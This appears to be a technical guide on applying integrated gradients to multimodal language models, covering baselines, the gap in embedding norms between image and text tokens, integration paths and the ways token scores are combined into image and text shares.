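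For models such as RoBERTa, which are trained to predict masked words, the mask token is a third option. Evidence on how well it works is mixed. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), the model's output at a sequence length of 100 was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding, so the mask was much closer to neutral. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared zero, mask, padding and mean embeddings in a RoBERTa model that measures how goal-oriented a text is. All four gave similar results in tests that removed or kept the highest-scoring words, but the mask was consistently the worst. They preferred zero, partly because it gave the lowest baseline output at most text lengths.

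Most multimodal language models have no trained mask token, because they learn to predict the next token instead of filling gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask as its IG baseline for a model whose training inputs constantly included it, and notes that zero and padding have no such trained meaning in ordinary next-token models. Training can also create an "absent" state for images. The training procedure for *V-REX* (2026), a model that reads veterinary X-rays, randomly set the image embedding to zero for one in 32 tokens, so a zero image embedding should resemble inputs from that model's training.

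An "empty question" usually means a row of padding embeddings as long as the original question. Deleting the question would shorten the sequence, and there is no straight line between sequences of different lengths. It is also worth checking which token the software uses, because token ID 0 is not always padding. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) set every token ID to 0 to make a baseline for a method related to IG. ID 0 is the first entry in the vocabulary, which in GPT-2 is an exclamation mark.

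### Keeping the structure of the prompt

A chat model's input also contains template tokens, which mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the answer should start. If the baseline removes these too, it is no longer a well-formed prompt, and the template tokens receive some of the attribution for the answer.

A structure-preserving baseline avoids this. The version in *Real Images, Worse Judgments* works as follows:

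1. Keep all template and special tokens.
2. Keep the attention mask, which determines the positions the model can read.
3. Replace the user's text with padding tokens, or with end-of-text tokens if the model has no padding token.
4. Replace the picture with a black one.

When IG is applied to embeddings, the template tokens are the same in the input and the baseline, so their attributions are exactly zero and the other tokens' attributions sum to the whole difference in the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues used a similar baseline for their translation network, setting every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers.

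The analyst still has to decide which text to replace. The prompt for the tumbleweed post contains the caption and an instruction such as "Does this post break the rules? Answer yes or no." If the baseline replaces both, the text total includes the credit the instruction gets for making "yes" a plausible answer. A moderator who wants to compare the caption with the picture should keep the instruction and replace only the caption.

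Image processors typically subtract an average color before the image reaches the vision encoder, so an array of zeros given to the encoder represents a color closer to gray than to black. To get a black baseline, the analyst should put a black image through the same processing as the real one.

### Pixels, image tokens or a later layer

IG can interpolate the picture itself, the image tokens that come out of the projector, or the vectors in a later layer.

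For pixel inputs, the image gradually brightens from a black baseline, and the analyst sums the pixel scores over each patch or the whole image. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) computed attributions for the question and image inputs rather than for an intermediate visual representation, so that the same measure could cover both modalities and different models.

To interpolate image tokens, the analyst runs the black image and the real one through the encoder and projector, then interpolates between the two sets of vectors. *Best of both worlds* (2021) similarly passed black, white, noisy, mean and median images through an image network to get baselines at a layer. The formula in *GrAInS* instead allows a masked or zero embedding as the starting point. Interpolating tokens takes less compute than interpolating pixels because the encoder doesn't have to run again at every step.

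However, the scores no longer correspond to exact places in the picture, because a vision encoder mixes information between patches. The token at the tumbleweed's position, for example, may also describe the empty street around it. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that image tokens are already organized by meaning when they enter the language model, while text tokens acquire meaning gradually. The encoder mixes information only within the image, so it does not turn image evidence into text evidence.

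Even so, the modality totals can change. Suppose the encoder turns a picture of strength $p$ into a token of strength $h = p^2$, and the target score is $F = hc = p^2c$, where $c$ is the strength of the caption. Everything starts at 0 and ends at 1, so the scores add up to 1 either way. Interpolating in pixels gives

$$A_{\text{image}} = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad A_{\text{text}} = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

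Interpolating in tokens gives the text and the image 50% each. In the other case, the image's share is 67%, even though the model and the baseline picture are the same.

Later layers create a more serious problem, because information has passed between the text and image tokens by then. In most of these models, each position can draw only on earlier ones, so when the image comes first, its information flows into the text positions but not the reverse.

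*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the vectors at chosen positions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with vectors from another run (the donor) and measured the advantage of using a matching donor. At the first layer tested, replacing the image positions gave an advantage of 0.960, and replacing the text positions gave none. By block 24, the figures were 0.374 and 0.364, while replacing the whole prompt gave 0.879. This is probably because much of the image evidence had become available at text positions.

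Adding up scores by position at such a layer will therefore credit the text with some of the image's contribution. If the two modalities contribute equally and half of the image's contribution has moved to text positions, the image's share will appear to be 25%. Interpolating before any information passes between the modalities is safer for computing modality totals. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* applied IG at the first block of the language model, which is early enough if the scores refer to the block's input. However, Captum, the library it used, scores a layer's output by default, and the first block's output comes after one round of attention.

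### Passing pixels and text embeddings together

Token IDs are whole numbers, so IG has to interpolate text embeddings instead. But multimodal models normally take pixels together with token IDs, and many use the ID of a placeholder token to find where the image belongs. In the Hugging Face forum post *Integrated gradients for explainability of VLMs*, Nico asked for help with a LLaVA model that could not take pixels and text embeddings in the same call.

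One solution is to do the model's first steps by hand. The analyst looks up the text embeddings, runs the image through the encoder and projector, inserts the image tokens at the placeholder positions and passes the finished sequence to the language model. Gradients can still flow back to the pixels. Some models compute positions from the token IDs, so the analyst has to supply the positions separately and should check that the output matches a normal run.

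The other solution is Captum's layer version of IG. It takes ordinary pixels and token IDs for both the input and the baseline, records the vectors each produces at the chosen layer, and interpolates between those vectors. This avoids the conflict, but the analyst has to choose the layer carefully, for the reasons above.

### Joint and conditional baselines

The analyst also has to decide whether to remove both modalities at once. A joint baseline removes both, while a conditional baseline removes one and holds the other fixed. Suppose a model gives these target scores:

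| Picture | Text | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 5 |
| Removed | Present | 2 |
| Present | Removed | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 1 |

The text total is 5 − 1 = 4 with the image held fixed, and the image total is 5 − 2 = 3 with the text held fixed. These add up to 7, but the joint difference is 5 − 1 = 4. The excess of 3 is the interaction between image and text, which both conditional totals include in full.

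With a joint baseline, IG divides the score difference of 4 between the two modalities. The four scores alone don't determine the division, because IG also uses the gradients between the baseline and the input. If the target score is $F = 1 + t + 3pt$, where $p$ and $t$ are the strengths of picture and text, IG gives 1.5 to the picture and 2.5 to the text. These totals can be expressed as percentages of the difference (37.5% and 62.5%). This would make little sense for the separate-baseline totals of 3 and 4, which add up to more than 4.

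Conditional totals don't require gradients. By completeness, each total equals the difference between the model's outputs in two runs, and IG only divides that difference among the tokens. Yuan and colleagues measure all three differences directly by masking the image, the text, and then both.

A conditional baseline is the right choice for questions about a single modality, such as which words of the caption mattered given this picture. *V-REX* makes the same kind of comparison while writing a report. At each step, it runs the model with and without the X-ray and amplifies the difference in word probabilities. This favors words that depend on the X-ray over words that the preceding text alone would predict.

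### Question words with the image held fixed

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used a conditional baseline in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, an early application of IG to a model with two modalities. The network answered questions about photographs by choosing from 3,000 possible answers, with 61.1% accuracy. For the baseline, the researchers replaced the question with padding and kept the photograph, because they wanted to know only how the question words affected the answer.

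The analysis excluded cases where the network gave the same answer to the empty question as to the original, since the scores would not be informative there. Excluding them is reasonable for studying words, but it also removes the cases where the question mattered least.

The network often relied on the wrong words. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very", but few of the words had high scores. It gave the same answer when Mudrakarta and colleagues changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and even when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking. Across the dataset, words such as "what", "how" and "there" often had the highest scores, while informative nouns often had very low ones. When the researchers replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated low-scoring noun, such as "tweet" or "childhood", the network repeated its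 answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right.

Mudrakarta and colleagues also deleted every word except those that most often had the top score. Keeping just one word, "color", preserved more than half of the original accuracy, but empty questions already preserved 44.3%. They concluded that the network relied largely on the image, but some of those correct answers may have come from guessing common answers regardless of the picture. Removing both the question and the picture would help separate the two explanations.

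The strongest evidence that the scores were useful came from attacks that put phrases with little content in front of every question. Some phrases were made from high-scoring words and others from low-scoring words.

| Phrase added before the question | Word scores | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | High | 35.5 |
| in not many words | High | 32.5 |
| what is the answer to | High | 31.7 |
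| answer this | Low | 55.7 |
| tell me | Low | 51.3 |
| answer this for me | Low | 49.8 |

Phrase length doesn't explain the gap, since "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words. If a question counts as correct only when the network answers it correctly with all three phrases, accuracy falls to 19% for the high-scoring group and 46.9% for the low-scoring group.

Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, tried similar attacks on VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people, with their questions about them. VizWiz was too small for reliable word scores, so Halbe computed them with a different model on a larger dataset, again using an empty question as the baseline. Among words with little content, the highest-scoring included "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how".

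The attacks also worked on two other models. Putting both "in not many words" and "what is the answer to" before each question reduced the accuracy of one model, Pythia, from 53% to 38.16%, close to the 35.43% it scored on empty questions. Pythia labeled 97% of the questions "unanswerable", up from 58%, which would leave a blind user with almost no answers. Accuracy didn't fall further because many VizWiz questions really are unanswerable.

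The follow-up is weaker evidence for the attributions. Halbe reported no control group of low-scoring phrases, and "answer this for me", which had one of the milder effects in 2018, reduced Pythia's accuracy to 46.27%. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore have come from adding any unfamiliar phrase to the question.

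## The integration path and the different scale of image and text embeddings

Standard IG follows a straight line from the chosen baselines to the real input, so every token covers the same fraction of its distance at the same time. Image embeddings usually have norms many times larger than those of text embeddings. On a path from zero, the model can therefore receive the image at nearly full strength while the text is still weak, which changes how IG divides credit between them.

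### The gap in embedding norms

A token's embedding norm is the length of its vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured these norms in several open models, using 1,000 examples from three image benchmarks. The table gives the average norms of tokens as they enter the language model.

| Model | Image tokens | Text tokens | Ratio |
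|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 |
| KimiVL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 |

The gap between image and text embedding norms depends a lot on the projector. Qwen2.5-VL's projector reduces the average norm of the vision encoder's vectors from 3,484 to 57, which is still far larger than that of the text embeddings. LLaVA-1.5's projector increases the average from 29 to 40. Ovis 2.5 takes its image vectors from a learned visual vocabulary instead, but their average norm is still 64.00, compared with 1.38 for text.

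Image tokens also differ from one another in norm. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured LLaVA-1.5 on 5,000 image-caption pairs and found norms of roughly 10 to 1,000 for image tokens and 0.3 to 1 for text tokens. The norms of two image tokens can therefore differ as much as those of an image token and a text token.

Krojer and colleagues built nine models from three language models and three vision encoders. In all nine, they found that image token vectors had larger norms than text token vectors, often by a factor of 10 to 100. The image vectors had larger values in every dimension, so an analyst can't remove the difference by dropping a few outlier dimensions.

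### Why a change of units doesn't matter

A large norm is harmless if it only reflects the units. Suppose we re-express an input as $u_i = c\,x_i$ and adjust the model to match, so that $G(u) = F(x)$. Then

$$(u_i - u'_i)\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial u_i} = c\,(x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

The factor $c$ cancels at every point on the path, so the IG score stays the same. The raw gradient is not multiplied by $c$, so it shrinks by that factor.

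*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves this for a family of methods that includes IG and Shapley values, and the proof also covers a shift of the zero point. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives the example of temperature, which should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The baseline has to be converted too, so a baseline of 0 °C becomes 32 °F, because 0 °F is a different temperature.

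Methods that score a token by the length of its raw gradient are risky for comparing modalities, because coordinates on a scale 66 times larger have gradients 66 times smaller, other things being equal. *Jacobian Scopes* proposes such scores for text, where the norms are similar. Dividing the image tokens by 66 and multiplying them back inside the model wouldn't correct IG, since this only changes the units. Without the multiplication, the model would receive different inputs from the ones it normally gets.

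The same layers process image and text tokens, so the difference in scale between their embeddings is not just a difference in units. Li and colleagues trained models with an extra layer that brought the vector length of image tokens to that of text tokens. With Llama-3.2-3B as the language model, the average score on nine benchmarks rose from 59.01 to 62.04. The added layer may have helped in other ways, but the result suggests that the difference in length affects what a model learns.

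### Image tokens arrive first

On a straight path from zero, a token with the embedding $x$ has the norm $\alpha\lVert x\rVert$ at the point $\alpha$. In Qwen2.5-VL, an average image token reaches the full norm of a text token at $\alpha = 0.015$. With 20 evenly spaced steps, the first gradient comes at $\alpha = 0.05$, where the image token has a norm of 2.8 and the text token has a norm of 0.04.

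Length alone doesn't determine how strongly the model responds, because most current language models normalize each vector before a layer reads it. Many use root-mean-square normalization (RMSNorm), which divides a vector by its typical entry:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\lVert x\rVert^2 + \epsilon}} \odot g$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions, $g$ is a learned factor for each dimension, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

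The effect on the path follows from this formula. What follows is a derivation, not a published measurement. Let $r = \lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{D}$ be the typical size of an entry in the real embedding. At the point $\alpha$ on the path, the first layer receives

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\alpha x) = s(\alpha)\,\frac{x}{r} \odot g, \qquad s(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha r}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 r^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

The direction never changes, and the strength $s$ rises from 0 to almost 1. Without $\epsilon$, $s$ would jump to 1 as soon as the path left zero. The table uses the Qwen2.5-VL norms with $D = 3{,}584$ and the common setting $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$.

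| Position on the path (α) | Strength of text token | Strength of image token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

After 1% of the path, the image token is almost at full strength, while the text token has reached only 14%. The slope of $s$ at zero is $r/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or about 950 for the image and 14 for the text. By $\alpha = 0.1$, the slope has fallen to 0.001 for the image and 2.7 for the text. The scores therefore come almost entirely from a short stretch of the path near zero.

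### How the order changes the shares

Since the image arrives first, IG on this path behaves much like adding the picture and then the words. This makes no difference when the two contribute independently. But suppose the target score is the product of the two strengths, so that it rises only when both are present. The image's part is then

$$A_{\text{image}} = \int_0^1 s_{\text{text}}(\alpha)\,s'_{\text{image}}(\alpha)\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}{\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert + \lVert x_{\text{image}}\rVert}.$$

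The exact value of $\epsilon$ does not matter as long as both tokens reach almost full strength by the end of the path. The image would get 50% of the product if the norms were equal, but with the measured norms it gets 15% in KimiVL, 2.6% in LLaVA-1.5 and 1.5% in Qwen2.5-VL.

If $p$ and $c$ in the earlier example, $F = c + 2pc$, were the strengths of an image token and a text token in Qwen2.5-VL, the picture would get an attribution of 0.03 and the caption 2.97. The picture's share would fall from a third to 1%, and the attributions would still satisfy completeness.

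A path from zero understates the image's contribution when the model needs both modalities, but overstates it when either one alone is enough to produce the whole effect. In the second case, the image would get 98.5% of the credit, because it would already have produced the effect before the text had any influence.

The same thing happens in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ gets all the credit because it is the smaller input along the path. If $x_1$ rose from just below $x_2$ to just above it, all the credit would switch to $x_2$. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, identify a common class of functions for which IG can be oversensitive to small changes in the input.

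### Scale in the residual stream

These percentages describe only the first normalization, and a full model will not reproduce them exactly. Each layer reads a normalized copy of a token but adds its result to the original vector, which keeps its length:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + \mathrm{Layer}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. Suppose a layer adds an update of length 5 to every token, at right angles to the token's embedding. The update turns an image token of length 57 by 5 degrees and a text token of length 0.86 by 80 degrees. The next layer therefore receives mostly the original embedding at the image position and mostly the update at the text position.

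On the path from zero, the image token is not as long as this update until $\alpha = 0.09$. The input to the second layer therefore keeps changing well beyond the first 1% of the path, which spreads out the image's credit and weakens the effect of the order. The text embedding never becomes as long as the update.

Measurements support the idea that the norm of an embedding matters in later layers. Li and colleagues found that image tokens changed direction less from one layer to the next than text tokens did. The difference was largest in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which have the largest gaps in norm between image and text tokens. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 to their input embeddings through the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by the fourth layer.

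The pattern has exceptions. In Ovis 2.5, image and text tokens changed direction at nearly the same rate despite the large gap between their norms. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers trained the language model along with the projector, the similarity of image tokens to their input embeddings fell from 0.96 to 0.10. So we can't predict the size of the path effect from the norms alone.

### Evidence from language models

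*Jacobian Scopes* found large gradients near zero in a text model, as we would expect from the derivation. In its example, the word "Columbia" led Llama-3.2 1B to predict "liberal", but at $\alpha = 0.01$ the gradients were largest on the first few tokens and fell off roughly exponentially with position. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

*Jacobian Scopes* attributes the first pattern to attention sinks, which are early positions that draw attention regardless of their content. In many multimodal prompts, the image comes before the question, so the same artifact could inflate the scores of image tokens. Leaving the opening template tokens unchanged may help, because the model then keeps its usual attention sink along the whole path.

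The benchmark results are less clear than the example. The table comes from a version of the benchmark that replaced the highest-ranked tokens with zero vectors instead of padding. Lower scores are again better, and IG used 20 steps.

| Model | LAMBADA: IG | LAMBADA: gradient × input | Translation: IG | Translation: gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.04 |
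| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.36 | −1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.12 | −1.11 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.87 | −1.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.34 | −1.17 |

IG did much worse than gradient times input on Llama-3.2 3B and Gemma 3 1B, but the two were practically tied on both Qwen models. On translation with Gemma 3 4B, IG beat every other method, including the three that *Jacobian Scopes* proposes. The results also depend on the type of test. The large gap on LAMBADA for Gemma 3 1B vanished when the test used padding instead of zeros (−0.81 for IG and −0.80 for gradient times input).

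These results may also exaggerate the problem for modality totals. Near zero, normalization produces large gradients at right angles to the token's embedding. These gradients cancel when we multiply them by the embedding, dimension by dimension, and add up the signed products. They don't cancel in the vector lengths that *Jacobian Scopes* used to rank tokens. Signed totals avoid this part of the distortion, but they still depend on the order in which the tokens arrive.

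### Steps and completeness error

If a short stretch near zero determines the scores, evenly spaced steps can miss it. The completeness error measures how much a calculation has missed:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\big|\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i - (F(x) - F(x'))\big|}{|F(x) - F(x')|}$$

If the target score is the sum of the normalized strengths of one image token and one text token, $s_{\text{image}} + s_{\text{text}}$, each token should get a score of about 1. The table shows the scores IG would give them with the Qwen2.5-VL norms, with the gradient taken at the end of each step.

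| Steps | Text score | Image score | Completeness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, evenly spaced | 0.26 | 0.0001 | 87% |
| 20, evenly spaced | 0.64 | 0.0005 | 68% |
| 1,000, evenly spaced | 0.99 | 0.53 | 24% |
| 20, concentrated near zero | 1.00 | 1.00 | under 1% |

With 20 evenly spaced steps, the image appears to contribute less than 0.1% of the total when it actually contributes half. The error would probably be smaller in a full model because of the residual stream, but using too few steps could still underestimate the contribution of the modality whose embeddings have larger norms.

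The last row uses the same straight path with different spacing. Substituting $\alpha = t^4$ gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t^4(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,4t^3\,dt,$$

which has exactly the same value as the original integral. Even steps in $t$ put many more points near the baseline, so the calculation needs no extra gradients. However, neither better spacing nor more steps can remove the order effect, which is part of the exact answer.

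The five integration steps in *GrAInS* and the eight in *Real Images, Worse Judgments* could therefore be far too few to estimate modality totals accurately if the path starts near zero.

Even a small completeness error doesn't guarantee accurate modality totals. An error of 5% of the total could be larger than the whole contribution of a modality with a 3% share, and errors of opposite sign in the two modalities can cancel. Two further checks help:

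- Double the number of steps and see whether each modality's total stays the same.
- Hold one modality fixed and apply IG to the other. The whole completeness error then belongs to the modality that moves.

### Other baselines and paths

The simplest way to avoid the stretch near zero is to start the path from a nonzero baseline. If the baseline and the real token have equally long embeddings at right angles to each other, the norm never falls below 71% of its full value on the line between them. The normalized vector then turns gradually and is halfway to the real token's direction at $\alpha = 0.5$, whether the embeddings have a length of 1 or 57, so image and text tokens would change at the same time.

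A black image and padding tokens may come close to this, but the analyst should check their norms. If the baseline embedding is only a third as long as the real one, the halfway point moves to $\alpha = 0.25$. A padding token with an embedding near zero would recreate the original problem for text. The analyst can also interpolate in pixels. The vision encoder then processes a real, though darker, picture at every step, and the tokens it produces probably have normal lengths.

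Other methods bend the path. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, keep it close to real words, since a straight line between two words can pass through regions the model never saw in training. One version of their method works like this:

1. Find the nearest neighbors of the current word in the embedding space.
2. Pick the neighbor that needs the smallest change to lie between the current word and the baseline in every dimension.
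3. Move the dimensions that lie outside this range to a point just inside it. The result is the next point on the path.
4. Continue from the chosen neighbor.

On a movie-review dataset, this reduced the average distance between path points and real words in DistilBERT, a small text classifier, from 0.344 to 0.229. Masking the 20% of words with the highest scores lowered the log-probability of the predicted class by 1.222, compared with 0.950 for standard IG. Sanyal and Ren report better results than IG in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. All of the models were text classifiers. Most multimodal models have no vocabulary of image tokens to search, so an analyst would have to collect image tokens from real pictures to use as neighbors.

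*Sequential Integrated Gradients* moves one word at a time from its baseline and leaves the rest of the sentence in place. The model therefore never processes a nearly empty input, but each word's score includes the full effect of its interactions with the others, so the scores need not add up to the change in output when all the words move together. LLaVA-1.5 would also need 576 separate integrals per image, one for each image token.

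Lundstrom and colleagues explain that guided paths are meant to reduce the noise that builds up along a straight line. Guided Integrated Gradients does this by first moving the features with the smallest gradients. This order is poorly suited to comparing modalities because the size of a raw gradient depends on the scale of the input. Coordinates with large values tend to have small gradients, so the path could again move the image first.

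Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, among methods that follow a single path without backtracking in any dimension, only standard IG, which uses a straight path, is both unaffected by changes of units and treats interchangeable inputs equally. The results of Sanyal and Ren's method, for example, can change with the units, because its path depends on distances between embeddings, and these change if we rescale some of the dimensions.

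Averaging the attributions over two paths, one that moves the whole image first and one that moves the text first, can remove the effect of scale from the modality totals while preserving completeness. The averaged totals are the Shapley values of the two modalities, which don't depend on the norms of the embeddings. The numerical integration still needs enough steps near zero if either baseline is zero.

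## From token scores to a share for each modality

IG produces one number for every dimension of every token's embedding, or about 2.1 million numbers for a prompt of 588 tokens with 3,584 dimensions each. To reduce these to one number for the image and one for the text, the analyst first combines dimensions into token scores and then combines token scores into a figure for each modality. Published methods differ at both steps, and the same scores can give an image share of 5% or 76% depending on the method.

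### From dimensions to tokens

*GrAInS* and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* add up a token's values with their signs. *AxBench* (2025) adds up their absolute values, and *Jacobian Scopes* takes the length of the vector the values form. The table applies the three rules to two invented tokens with two dimensions each.

| Token | Values | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
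| Image token | +0.50, −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Text token | +0.10, +0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Signed sums give the text token a share 20 times as large as the image token's, while the other two rules give the image token a share about five times as large as the text token's.

A strong argument for the signed sum is that it doesn't depend on the axes of the embedding space. Suppose a token differs from its baseline by (1, 1) and the average gradient along the path is (1, −1). The two values are 1 and −1, with a signed sum of 0, an absolute sum of 2 and a length of 1.41. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and adjust the model to match, its behavior doesn't change. The difference becomes (√2, 0) and the gradient (0, −√2), so both values are 0. The signed sum is still 0, but the absolute sum and the length have both dropped to 0.

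Tests of faithfulness don't clearly favor one rule. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compared vector lengths with averages over the dimensions, using models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Averages rank tokens in the same order as signed sums. When the test removed the highest-ranked words, vector lengths did better in most cases. When it kept only those words, IG with averages was among the most faithful methods, and the differences between methods were mostly small. These tests only check the ranking of tokens. Comparing modalities also requires scores that add up to the change in the target score, and only signed sums do that.

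### One set of scores, five image shares

Suppose the target score rises by 2.0 from the baseline to the input, and the tokens have these signed scores:

- Of 576 image tokens, 318 score +0.01 and 258 score −0.01.
- Of 12 text tokens, 8 score +0.2 and 4 score −0.05.

The table shows five ways to compare the modalities. The image share is the image value divided by the sum of the image and text values.

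| Rule | Image | Text | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.60 | 1.40 | 30% |
| Absolute sum | 5.76 | 1.80 | 76% |
| Mean absolute score per token | 0.01 | 0.15 | 6% |
| Highest score | 0.01 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Number of tokens among the top 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |

Under the signed sum, the 30% is the share of the 2.0 increase that IG attributes to the image. No other rule in the table gives figures that add up to 2.0.

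**Absolute sum.** The 76% is the image's share of the total size of all contributions, ignoring sign. Image tokens raise the target score by 3.18 and lower it by 2.58, while text tokens raise it by 1.6 and lower it by 0.2. *Cross-attention enables deep learning on limited omics-imaging-clinical data* uses absolute sums of Shapley values for a lung-cancer model that combines images, gene expression and clinical records. Its stated aim is to measure whether each kind of data contributes actively, in either direction.

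Under this rule, noise can look like activity. If the signs of the 576 image scores were random, their signed sum would typically be about 0.24 from zero, but the sum of their absolute values would still be 5.76.

**Mean absolute score per token.** The 6% means that an average text token has 15 times the score of an average image token. Averages are useful when the pieces differ in length for reasons that don't matter. For example, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores within each sentence, so a sentence doesn't score higher just because it is long. But an average measures a modality's evidence per token, not its total evidence.

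Two studies of model compression show how far apart averages and sums can be. *VEQ* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) averaged raw gradients per token over 128 captioned images, and the average for text was 22.4 times that for images. *MoMoVL* (Lee and Lee, 2026) summed absolute gradients over all the tokens of each modality, and the total for text was only 5.56 times that for images. These ratios correspond to image shares of 4% and 15%. The studies used different models, so the choice between averaging and summing explains only part of the gap. Raw gradients also depend on the scale of the embeddings, so neither figure measures how much the images contributed.

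**Highest score.** The 5% compares only the highest-scoring word with the highest-scoring patch, so one faulty score can change it completely.

**Number of tokens among the top 20.** This is the number of image tokens in a list that a reviewer might see, and it depends heavily on the list's length. In the example, the image has none of the top 8 tokens, 12 of the top 20 and 92 of the top 100. Ranking by absolute value would reduce the image's count in the top 20 from 12 to 8, because the four negative text tokens would replace four image tokens.

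A joint list can still be useful for choosing individual tokens. *GrAInS* compared steering based on the top tokens from both modalities with steering based on image tokens or text tokens alone. LLaVA-1.6-7B selected the better response in 48.35% of cases with the joint list, 46.47% with image tokens only and 44.30% with text tokens only. Because a joint list requires comparable scores, Yuan and colleagues calibrate image and text scores before ranking them together.

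### Why signed totals don't depend on the number of pieces

The number of tokens a modality is divided into doesn't affect its signed sum as long as the model and the path stay the same, so a sum over 576 tokens can be fairly compared with a sum over 12.

To see why, let $I$ be the set of all numbers in the image input and $T$ the set of all numbers in the text input. Define a function of just two variables,

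$$G(p, t) = F\big(x'_I + p\,(x_I - x'_I),\; x'_T + t\,(x_T - x'_T)\big).$$

The variable $p$ fades in the whole image, from its baseline at 0 to the real image at 1, and $t$ does the same for the text. The standard IG path fades both in together, so $p = t = \alpha$. By the chain rule, the derivative of $G$ with respect to $p$ on this path is

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial p}(\alpha, \alpha) = \sum_{i \in I} (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

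Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial p}(\alpha, \alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_{i \in I} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = A_{\text{image}}.$$

The left side is the IG score of $p$ when we apply IG to $G$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). It doesn't involve tokens or patches, so the signed scores add up to the same total whether we divide the image into 4 pieces or 576, evenly or unevenly. The same proof works for text.

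An analyst can also use the formula to check token-level code. Running the model twice, with slightly different image strengths and the same text strength, gives an estimate of the derivative at each point. This needs no gradients, but the model must run at high enough numerical precision for the small difference between the two outputs to be meaningful.

The proof does not cover changes to the model or its input. If the analyst sends the image at a higher resolution, the model receives different tokens, which may contain details that were missing before. $F$ is then a different function, so a change in the image total can be legitimate. The proof also does not show that the baseline and path are well chosen. A path that introduces the image first can distort the total, and the distortion is the same for any number of pieces.

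### What happens to the other rules

Absolute sums depend on how the input is divided into pieces. Suppose the analyst scores image tokens in pairs instead of singly, and pairs each of the 258 negative tokens with a positive one. Each of these pairs has a score of 0. The remaining 60 positive tokens form 30 pairs with a score of 0.02 each. The image's signed total is still 0.60, but its absolute sum falls from 5.76 to 0.60, and its share falls from 76% to 25%. If the analyst treats the whole image as one piece and the whole text as another, the image's share is 30%.

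Splitting a piece of the input can raise the absolute sum but never lower it, because $|a + b| \le |a| + |b|$. For example, an analyst who applies IG to the pixels of an image for Gemma 3 can group the scores into 4,096 small patches or into the 256 larger squares that match the tokens. The absolute sum over the patches will be at least as large as the one over the squares, even though the model and image are the same.

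Averages and maxima, by contrast, tend to lower a modality's share when its input is split into more tokens. If we cut every image token into four equal parts with a quarter of the score each, the image's mean absolute score drops from 0.01 to 0.0025 and its share from 6% to 1.6%. If we use the highest score instead of the mean, the image's share drops from 5% to 1.2%.

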